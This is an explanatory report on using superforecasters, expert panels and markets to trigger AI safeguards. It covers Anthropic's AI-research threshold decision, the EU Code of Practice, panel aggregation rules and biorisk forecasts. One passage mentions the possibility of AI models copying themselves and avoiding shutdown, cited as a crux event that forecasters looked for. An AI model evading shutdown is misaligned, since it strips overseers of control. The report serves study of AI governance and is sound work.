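# Independent forecasters and expert panels as sources of AI safeguard triggers

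## What a safeguard trigger is and where outside forecasts enter today

A safeguard trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which the developer of an AI model must add protections or stop or delay an activity. These triggers are part of the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the leading developers have since jointly promised to produce such frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and legislators in the European Union and California have begun to require them.

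Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Of twelve published policies, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

The developer mostly judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold or is about to. Forecasters outside the company could inform that judgement or, in the strongest version of the idea, replace it. In that version, a panel, a market or an AI system would estimate the probability of the danger, and the developer would have to have safeguards in place once the probability reached an agreed level.

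Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, paid searches for weaknesses, and security controls. A model reaches a higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, when a well-funded team could use it in place of a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world.

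To apply either description, somebody has to decide how much help is significant, and on what evidence. Anthropic writes in the same policy that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

### Observed and forecast crossings

A crossing is the moment when a model first reaches a capability threshold. A trigger can depend on an observed crossing, in which case safeguards are required once the developer's tests show that a model has the capability. It can also depend on a forecast crossing. For example, safeguards could be required once the estimated probability of a crossing within the next nine months reaches 20%.

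The practical difference is lead time, the interval between the trigger firing and the crossing or harm it should precede. Suppose a company needs eight months to train classifiers, vet trusted customers and harden its servers. A model crosses the threshold in March, and the company's tests detect this in April. If work on the safeguards starts then, they are ready in December, nine months after the crossing. To have them ready by March, the company would have had to start the previous July, when it may have had no model to test.

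A company can also close the gap by holding the finished model back until the safeguards exist. This delays release, but it works for harm that would reach the world through a public product, and an observed crossing may then be a sufficient trigger. It works less well against theft, because a thief can take a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as soon as they exist. It also doesn't help when the danger comes from the company's own use of the model for research.

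A forecast trigger gives a company more time to prepare, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose preparing early costs C and would avoid a loss of H if the threshold is crossed. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds C/H. If H is ten times C, the company should act at 10%. But when a well-founded forecast is exactly 10%, no crossing will follow in nine cases out of ten. A company that acts on such a forecast and sees no crossing can't conclude that the forecast was bad, but it will have paid for safeguards when its competitors may not have.

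### Who decides now: Anthropic's threshold decision

In November 2026 Anthropic decided, based on its own forecast, that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in effective scale. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

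The decision appeared in the company's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had happened in the past. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and on how fast its work as a whole was advancing, not on anything it had observed in its existing models. In the system card (the safety documentation) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is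 about where the research is heading.

The argument for allowing expectations is again that safety decisions need lead time. Anthropic told investors that much of the evidence on acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark results show a faster trend, the research behind them is over, so a safety decision that waits for the trend comes too late to govern that research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. At that figure, a rule that counted only observed acceleration would have left the threshold unmet.

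But an expectation leaves more to the developer's judgement than a test result does. Zinner found that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The baseline is also an estimate, since it includes the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. The share of the speed-up that comes from automation, rather than from more staff or computing power, is another estimate. Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

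The choice of forecasting model can matter as much as the data. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026) offers a guess that overall AI progress would double once AI made research staff about five times faster. By its reading, another group's published model puts the figure at about eight. A company whose staff worked six times faster would therefore have crossed a threshold of doubled progress under the first figure but not the second. Anthropic seemed to be relying on its own model, less conservative than either, and the paper asks the company to publish that model or have third parties review it privately.

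Anthropic also has a large stake in how others receive its forecast. A week after the announcement, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was preparing to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $63 billion in total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which is the process this threshold measures. It is not obvious whether this stake pushes the company toward or away from declaring the threshold met. Doing so brings safety work and scrutiny, but it also signals to investors that the plan is succeeding.

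Under Anthropic's formal procedure, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. For models past the AI-research threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted report and comment on it publicly, but has no veto.

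Meeting the threshold also has softer consequences than the word "trigger" suggests. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development, but they are separate from the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. After the November announcement, it was still evaluating the implications. A critic of this version of the policy wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Across the industry, companies have also been the main source of information about the risks of their own technology, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

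### Outside sources and the vocabulary of forecasting

Four kinds of outsider could supply a number in place of the developer. Superforecasters are generalists who need no background in virology but have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually earned in tournaments on politics, economics and other public events.

Expert panels consist of domain experts, who specialise in the subject of the question but whose record as forecasters may be unknown. Organisers can poll them through structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining their probability estimates. In the Delphi method, for example, the experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between.

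On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 20%.

AI forecasting systems are language models, often with access to search, that answer the same questions cheaply and in bulk. The economist Jason Abaluck has proposed using their forecasts to regulate AI.

All four can produce a probability forecast, which is a number from 0 to 100% for how likely an event is. The forecast can later be compared with whether the event happened. One way to judge such forecasts is by their calibration. Events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration can be measured only over many forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain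 every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30% probability that some model will cross a threshold by June scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if one does and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if none does. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, because someone who believes p but reports q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

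The score does little to distinguish between forecasters of rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year and another gives it 3%, and nothing happens, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. These scores are nearly the same, even though the second forecaster put the risk three times as high.

A conditional forecast is the probability of an event if another event happens, for example the chance of a deadly engineered epidemic by 2030 if AI models can guide a novice through making a virus. If forecasters give one probability for the case where the condition is met and another for the case where it isn't, at most one of the two can be scored, because only one case will occur. A conditional forecast also does not necessarily describe cause and effect. Forecasters might put the risk higher if a company adopts strict safeguards, because a company that adopts them has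 probably seen something alarming. The question writer has to rule out that reading.

### Three jobs for a forecast

A forecast can help set a threshold, predict when a model will cross it, or estimate how much safeguards reduce the danger. These uses require different questions and often different people.

Setting a threshold means estimating how much harm a given ability would add. Anterola and colleagues do this by dividing the danger into attack pathways. For each pathway, expected yearly harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success does $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to $300 million. The original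 $100 million is the baseline risk, and the additional $200 million comes from uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker can do with the model's help.

Experts can supply the inputs where data are missing. Anterola and colleagues treat the success rates and attack volumes in their cyber model as illustrations. A mature version would replace them with structured expert estimates and other evidence. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any number. Forecasts cannot determine how much added harm is tolerable, because that is a choice about values. Legislators have so far approached that choice indirectly, through laws in California and New York that define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

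Predicting when a model will cross a threshold requires a question with a checkable answer, which existing thresholds rarely provide. Companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify a crossing even after it happens. Thresholds also differ between companies. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on added harm at severe scale. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's, so a forecast about one does not apply to the other.

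An organiser can get round this by asking whether a company will announce a crossing. But the announcement would also depend on the company's lawyers and its share sale, so the forecast would only indirectly be about the ability. A trigger built on that forecast would again depend on the developer's judgement.

Estimating the effect of safeguards requires conditional forecasts. In a hypothetical example, a panel might put the yearly chance of some attack at 2% without AI, 5% with a capable model freely available, and 3% with the model behind classifiers and identity checks. The safeguards would then remove two of the three percentage points that the model adds. Surveys of experts often do not produce such estimates. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of specialists, mostly from universities and nonprofits, on which safety measures work.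 At least 91% thought every measure technically feasible, and between 70% and 91% agreed that incident reporting and the sharing of security information were effective, depending on the type of risk. Such answers can help a developer choose among measures, but they do not show how much the measures reduce risk, which a developer needs to know to judge whether the safeguards are enough.

### Advisory and binding use

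When a forecast is advisory, a developer or regulator reads it and is free to disregard it. A binding forecast automatically creates an obligation to act when it reaches a set level. In arrangements between these two, a high forecast might oblige a company to run a fresh evaluation or explain publicly why it disagrees. A fully binding arrangement needs a fixed question, a named source, a set probability and someone outside the company who can enforce the result.

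Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) wrote the most official text on forecasting when AI models will cross risk thresholds, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter is for providers of the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is one voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, which the European Commission has enforced against these providers since August 2, 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached.

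The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and the signatory has to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Under the Code, estimates "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". This provision is optional and ambiguous, since "produced with other providers" may describe only the other estimates or the forecasts and surveys as well. On the narrower reading, the provision covers only estimates that the companies pool among themselves. It doesn't forbid a company to use an independent panel, though, and elsewhere in the chapter the drafters list expert panels and the forecasting of general trends among the ways to gather information about a risk.

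Two further provisions give forecasts some practical weight. If a risk is "reasonably foreseeable" to become unacceptable soon, signatories must take appropriate measures before they proceed. That is a trigger on a forecast, with the signatory as the forecaster. And when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable they must leave a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose past timelines had repeatedly come out too late would, on a natural reading, owe a wider margin. (The Code's own phrase "trigger points" means something else, the moments at which a company runs lighter tests during development.)

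For the timeline estimate, companies can copy a template framework published by METR (2025). It is based mainly on the Code and has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. It is harder to see how signatories fill in such sections and whether they pool their forecasts. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office used the signatories' fourth joint meeting, on July 17, 2026, to discuss how information on the real-world use of models could support risk assessment. Under the Code, companies also gather such information to improve their timeline estimates.

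Outside forecasters already advise AI developers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs studies in which superforecasters and domain experts answer the same questions. It was co-founded by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters. Its chief executive says the institute has informed decisions on frontier companies' scaling policies (another name for safety frameworks) but cannot make many of the details public. This work has mostly concerned AI-enabled biological and cyber risk and the safeguards against them. The claim is plausible, given the institute's published studies on the same subjects, but outsiders cannot tell which decisions changed or by how much. They also could not tell if a company had received an unwelcome forecast and ignored it.

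The institute has also worked on making forecasting questions checkable. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $358,850 to it for "operationalizing and forecasting tripwire capability evaluations of advanced AI systems". A tripwire evaluation tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Operationalizing it means specifying the task, the score and the test conditions precisely enough that two people judging separately would agree on whether a model had passed. Forecasters can then estimate when a model will first pass, and a developer can count back from that date to work out when it must start on safeguards.

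No developer appears to have bound itself to an outside forecast. Anthropic comes closest in its recommendations for the industry. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. That would move the judgement outside the company, but the third parties would be reviewing the developer's case, not acting on a forecast.

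## How panels of forecasters and experts produce a probability

To get a probability from a panel, the organisers write a question, recruit people to answer it, collect first estimates, let the panellists exchange reasons, collect revised estimates and combine them into one number. If a trigger requires a developer to act when that number exceeds a fixed threshold, the organisers' choices at any step can determine whether the developer must act.

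### Writing the question

A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known. "Will AI be dangerous by 2030?" cannot resolve, because people will still disagree about the answer in 2031. A resolvable version specifies the event, the deadline and the source used to determine the answer.

A carefully worded question can still exclude a relevant event. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey closed on June 10. Two days later the US government ordered a halt to all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order cut off many of the models' users, but it did not count under the criteria in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) because both models had already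 been released. A trigger tied to that question would therefore not have fired.

When nobody can measure an outcome directly, organisers sometimes use the panel's own later opinion to settle the question. In LEAP's first survey, they asked which of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid AI progress) panellists would choose in 2030 as closest to reality. The answers are predicted shares of the panel's votes, but they are easy to misread as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 20% for "rapid" even though their probability of rapid progress is zero. The blogger titotal analysed this error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

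### Recruiting the panel

Organisers want people who both know the subject and forecast well, but they rarely find them. They are also limited to people who agree to take part. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared the experts they invited with those who responded. Of the invited experts, 14% had ties to effective altruism, a social movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of the invited experts but 8% of respondents.

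Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to answers from over-represented groups and more to the others, which barely changed the overall results. This suggests that imbalances in the traits they recorded had little effect, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as how worried people already were when they were invited.

### First estimates and revision

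Panellists normally make their first estimates alone, so that the most senior or most talkative person doesn't set the range for everyone else. The background material can still influence them. LEAP panellists who forecast the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI saw a current figure of 2%, which a later version of the source revised to about 4%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, and there is no way to know what the median would have been if the panellists had seen the revised figure.

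In the Delphi method, experts then see the group's answers and can revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to question 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They collected ratings and written reasons in September 2025. In October and again in November, they sent back charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and summaries of them, and invited the experts to change their answers. Such feedback can remove disagreements caused by different readings of a definition. It can also draw people towards the middle of the group for no good reason, so convergence alone is weak evidence that the group is right.

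The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified form of the Delphi method. Panellists study the question and answer it privately. They then discuss the anonymous answers with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and clear up ambiguities. Afterwards, they each make a second private estimate. They do not have to agree, because the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

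For an uncertain quantity, the facilitator asks for four things in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and the panellist's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first makes people think about extremes before they settle on a best guess. Suppose a panellist expects between 10 and 50 attacks of some type next year, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence in the range. To compare her range with those of panellists who gave other confidence levels, the organisers can rescale every range to 90% confidence. For hers, they multiply each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. Her lower limit becomes 20 − 1.5 × 10 = 5, and her upper limit becomes 20 + 1.5 × 30 = 65.

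In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose IDEA for their models of AI-enabled cyberattacks because there was too little historical data. Their experts estimate each part of an attack separately, giving a most likely value and a range.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Delphi and IDEA organisers usually weight every panellist equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers already know the answers. Experts answer them alongside the real questions, giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th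 and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the expected pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. For example, two experts, Anna and Ben, might each answer ten test questions. The truth falls inside Anna's 5th-to-95th percentile range all ten times, five times on each side of her median, and she scores about 0.55. The truth falls outside Ben's range four times, twice at each end, and the other six cases are split evenly around his median. He scores about 0.10. The organisers multiply this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and they give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. If Anna and Ben give equally narrow ranges, her answers to the real questions count more than five times as much as his.

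The method needs test questions that resemble the real ones. For cyber risk, organisers could ask about the previous year's incidents. But there are no earlier cases to ask about for the first AI-enabled catastrophe of its kind, and an expert who estimates routine incidents well may have no special skill at judging something new.

### Combining the answers

Three rules are common for combining panellists' probabilities with equal weight. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of panellists. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when the number of panellists is even. For the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). They multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back with *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*).

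Suppose five panellists estimate the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%, and a developer must add safeguards if the panel's figure reaches 1%. The median is 0.5%, so the developer wouldn't have to add them. The mean is 4.58%, which would require them. The panel could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which are about 0.0010, 0.0030, 0.0050, 0.0204 and 0.25. The result is about 0.0095, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94%, just below the threshold.

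Small changes in membership matter as much as the rule:

| Panel | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2%, 20% | 0.5% | 0.94% | 4.58% |
| The same without the panellist at 20% | 0.4% | 0.42% | 0.73% |
| The panellist at 0.1% replaced by a second at 20% | 2% | 2.8% | 8.56% |

None of the rules fires the trigger if the most worried panellist drops out, but all of them do if a second worried person replaces the most sceptical panellist.

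There are reasonable arguments for each rule. A regulator who thinks each of the five equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 20% contributes four percentage points to the expected risk. The median is useful because an extreme answer may come from a misread question or a typing error, and one such answer moves the median very little. With the geometric mean of odds, evidence that triples every panellist's odds also triples the panel's odds, which is convenient when a panel updates often. But the geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers. If the panellist at 0.1% had said 0.01%, the panel's figure would have been 0.60% instead of 0.94%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

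LEAP's organisers mostly report medians, but use means for the three progress scenarios, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues cite a finding that averaging the distributions of well-calibrated forecasters produces a distribution that is not well calibrated. No rule for combining forecasts is best for every purpose, so a contract or regulation that relies on a panel has to name one in advance. Otherwise, whoever picks the rule after seeing the forecasts could decide whether the trigger fires.

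### Two groups that stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The results, published in 2024, showed how much the choice of panellists can matter. The institute had picked two groups of 11 people because the groups disagreed. The sceptical group contained nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

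Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

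A trigger set at 1% would have fired on the concerned group's final figure, which was twenty times the threshold, but not on the sceptics' figure, which was one-eighth of it. The two groups were not representative samples of superforecasters and experts in general, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about either population. The participants failed to converge even though they could summarise one another's arguments well, so more discussion would probably not have produced an agreed number.

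The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR, the model evaluator, or a similar group finding that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. A panel of such sceptics would tend to raise its forecast only after tests had found the danger, so a trigger that relied on it would lose much of its lead time.

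### LEAP, a standing panel

LEAP, which began in June 2025, surveys the same people roughly once a month. Its first three surveys drew responses from 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters receive $1,000. There are also prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve.

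The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on many questions. In the survey of April and May 2026, both groups' medians put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80%. The definition required AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at an affordable cost, and a majority of the panel would have to agree that it existed. If it came, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time human experts need. The experts said 3.4 hours and the superforecasters said 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a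 preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In the next survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's release by 2030.

Groups can have similar medians even when their individual members disagree widely. Across the first three surveys, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Two groups can also agree and both be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* reports that in an earlier tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-term questions, and both underestimated AI progress.

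### The objection about sceptical forecasters

Some people in the AI safety community doubt that superforecasters should advise AI companies. One critic argued that superforecasters wrongly dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI, and so the institute's advice has plausibly made companies' safety policies worse. A company that consults people who put the risk at 0.1% may conclude that it needs fewer safeguards.

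Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied that superforecasters and domain experts have so far agreed fairly closely on biological and cyber risks, the main subjects of this work. He cited the institute's published study of AI-enabled biological risk as an example.

If virologists and superforecasters give similar answers about biological weapons, a company gains little by choosing the superforecasters. It could still gain from that choice on the loss of human control over AI, where the 2023 project found the widest gap between experts and superforecasters. LEAP's 2026 results don't settle whether that gap remains. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no matching figures for superforecasters.

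A low forecast also weakens a policy only if the policy's trigger is set above that forecast. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 project considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of a disaster on that scale. A developer that used sceptical forecasters could set its trigger at 0.1%, but would then depend on their ability to tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.2% risk, which almost no track record can demonstrate.

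### A panel whose questions do not resolve

The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave much higher numbers. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If organisations and governments took no further measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, both fell to 12%.

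LEAP's forecasts allow a rough comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, from any AI cause, by 2050. If one occurred, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031. Saeri's panel gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from one category of risk alone, although its example for deaths was a million rather than 50. Saeri's figure may be higher partly because it covers harms to democracy and privacy, which LEAP's question left out, and partly because it is a mean rather than a median. Saeri's experts also rated only risks in their own specialities, about which they may be unusually worried.

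Many of the questions in the Delphi study have no agreed way to resolve, so no one can use events to tell which panel was closer. Nobody has specified who would decide in 2030 whether democracy had suffered catastrophic harm, or whether AI was the cause. On the study's scale, severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The researchers described the countermeasures in one sentence and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

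Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. They still write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and probably require countermeasures. The figures depend too much on the wording to be used that way. The study is more useful as a record of which risks specialists rank highest and why, though even the ranking depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named their top concerns, but twentieth when risks were ranked by severity.

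### Scarce experts, cost and time

A company that wanted a better panel might struggle to find qualified people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 specialists considered domain experts the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. Experts who understand both a field such as virology and the state of AI are rarer still, and the participants thought meaningful estimates required both kinds of knowledge. They suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted that generalists could judge how much an AI model helps with one technical step of a cyberattack. The paper also describes elicitation as slow and costly, since it usually needs a structured setting and an experienced facilitator.

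If all of LEAP's 339 experts and 60 superforecasters complete a survey, their basic pay totals about $61,500, or more than $10,000 per question. Prizes, staff and software cost extra. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the institute's expert panel. These sums are small for a frontier AI company but large for a nonprofit that wants to stay independent of such companies.

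Time is a harder constraint. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists long duration and participant dropout among the traditional limits of Delphi studies. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds over three months, 58 of their 272 experts did not finish all three, and the results came out seven months after the last round. New models come out faster than that. METR published its result for the Mythos preview on May 8, 2026, and by June 12 Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A three-month Delphi study of the preview that began in early April would have ended in July, after both releases.

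A standing panel is quicker, because its members already know the procedure. Each of LEAP's two spring surveys was open for about three weeks. Three weeks is still slow for a company that wants a verdict on a finished model before launch, but the company can ask earlier. For example, it can ask in January whether any model will pass a specified test by September, and the panel can revise its answer every month until then.

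## Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Few people have the skills to make a dangerous virus, and AI developers test their models partly to find out whether the models could supply those skills. Researchers can't tell from a test score alone how much more likely an epidemic has become, so they have turned to panels of forecasters and experts to estimate this.

### The 2025 study

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate how large language models (LLMs) might change the risk of an epidemic. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

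The median expert on the panel forecast a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute then described thirteen results that AI models might achieve on capability tests in the first quarter of 2026, and asked for a new forecast assuming each result in turn. For several of them, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%. Since such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths in 2028.

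The superforecasters gave similar answers. In the institute's earlier tournament on existential risks, by contrast, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than the experts did (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%.

These medians hide wide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* charts six of the thirteen scenarios with a 95% confidence interval around each median. These intervals show how precisely the study estimated the median, not how much individual forecasts varied. A later survey by the institute, which asked 77 forecasters about almost the same outcome, gives a better idea of the spread. Parry, Williams and colleagues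 report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference between the two figures.

Part of the rise to 1.5% may reflect the better models that panellists would expect to follow, rather than the capability itself. Panellists had to imagine that models would match top virologists by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. Anyone who learned this would also conclude that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, and that models would be even better by 2028.

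### The virology threshold and its early crossing

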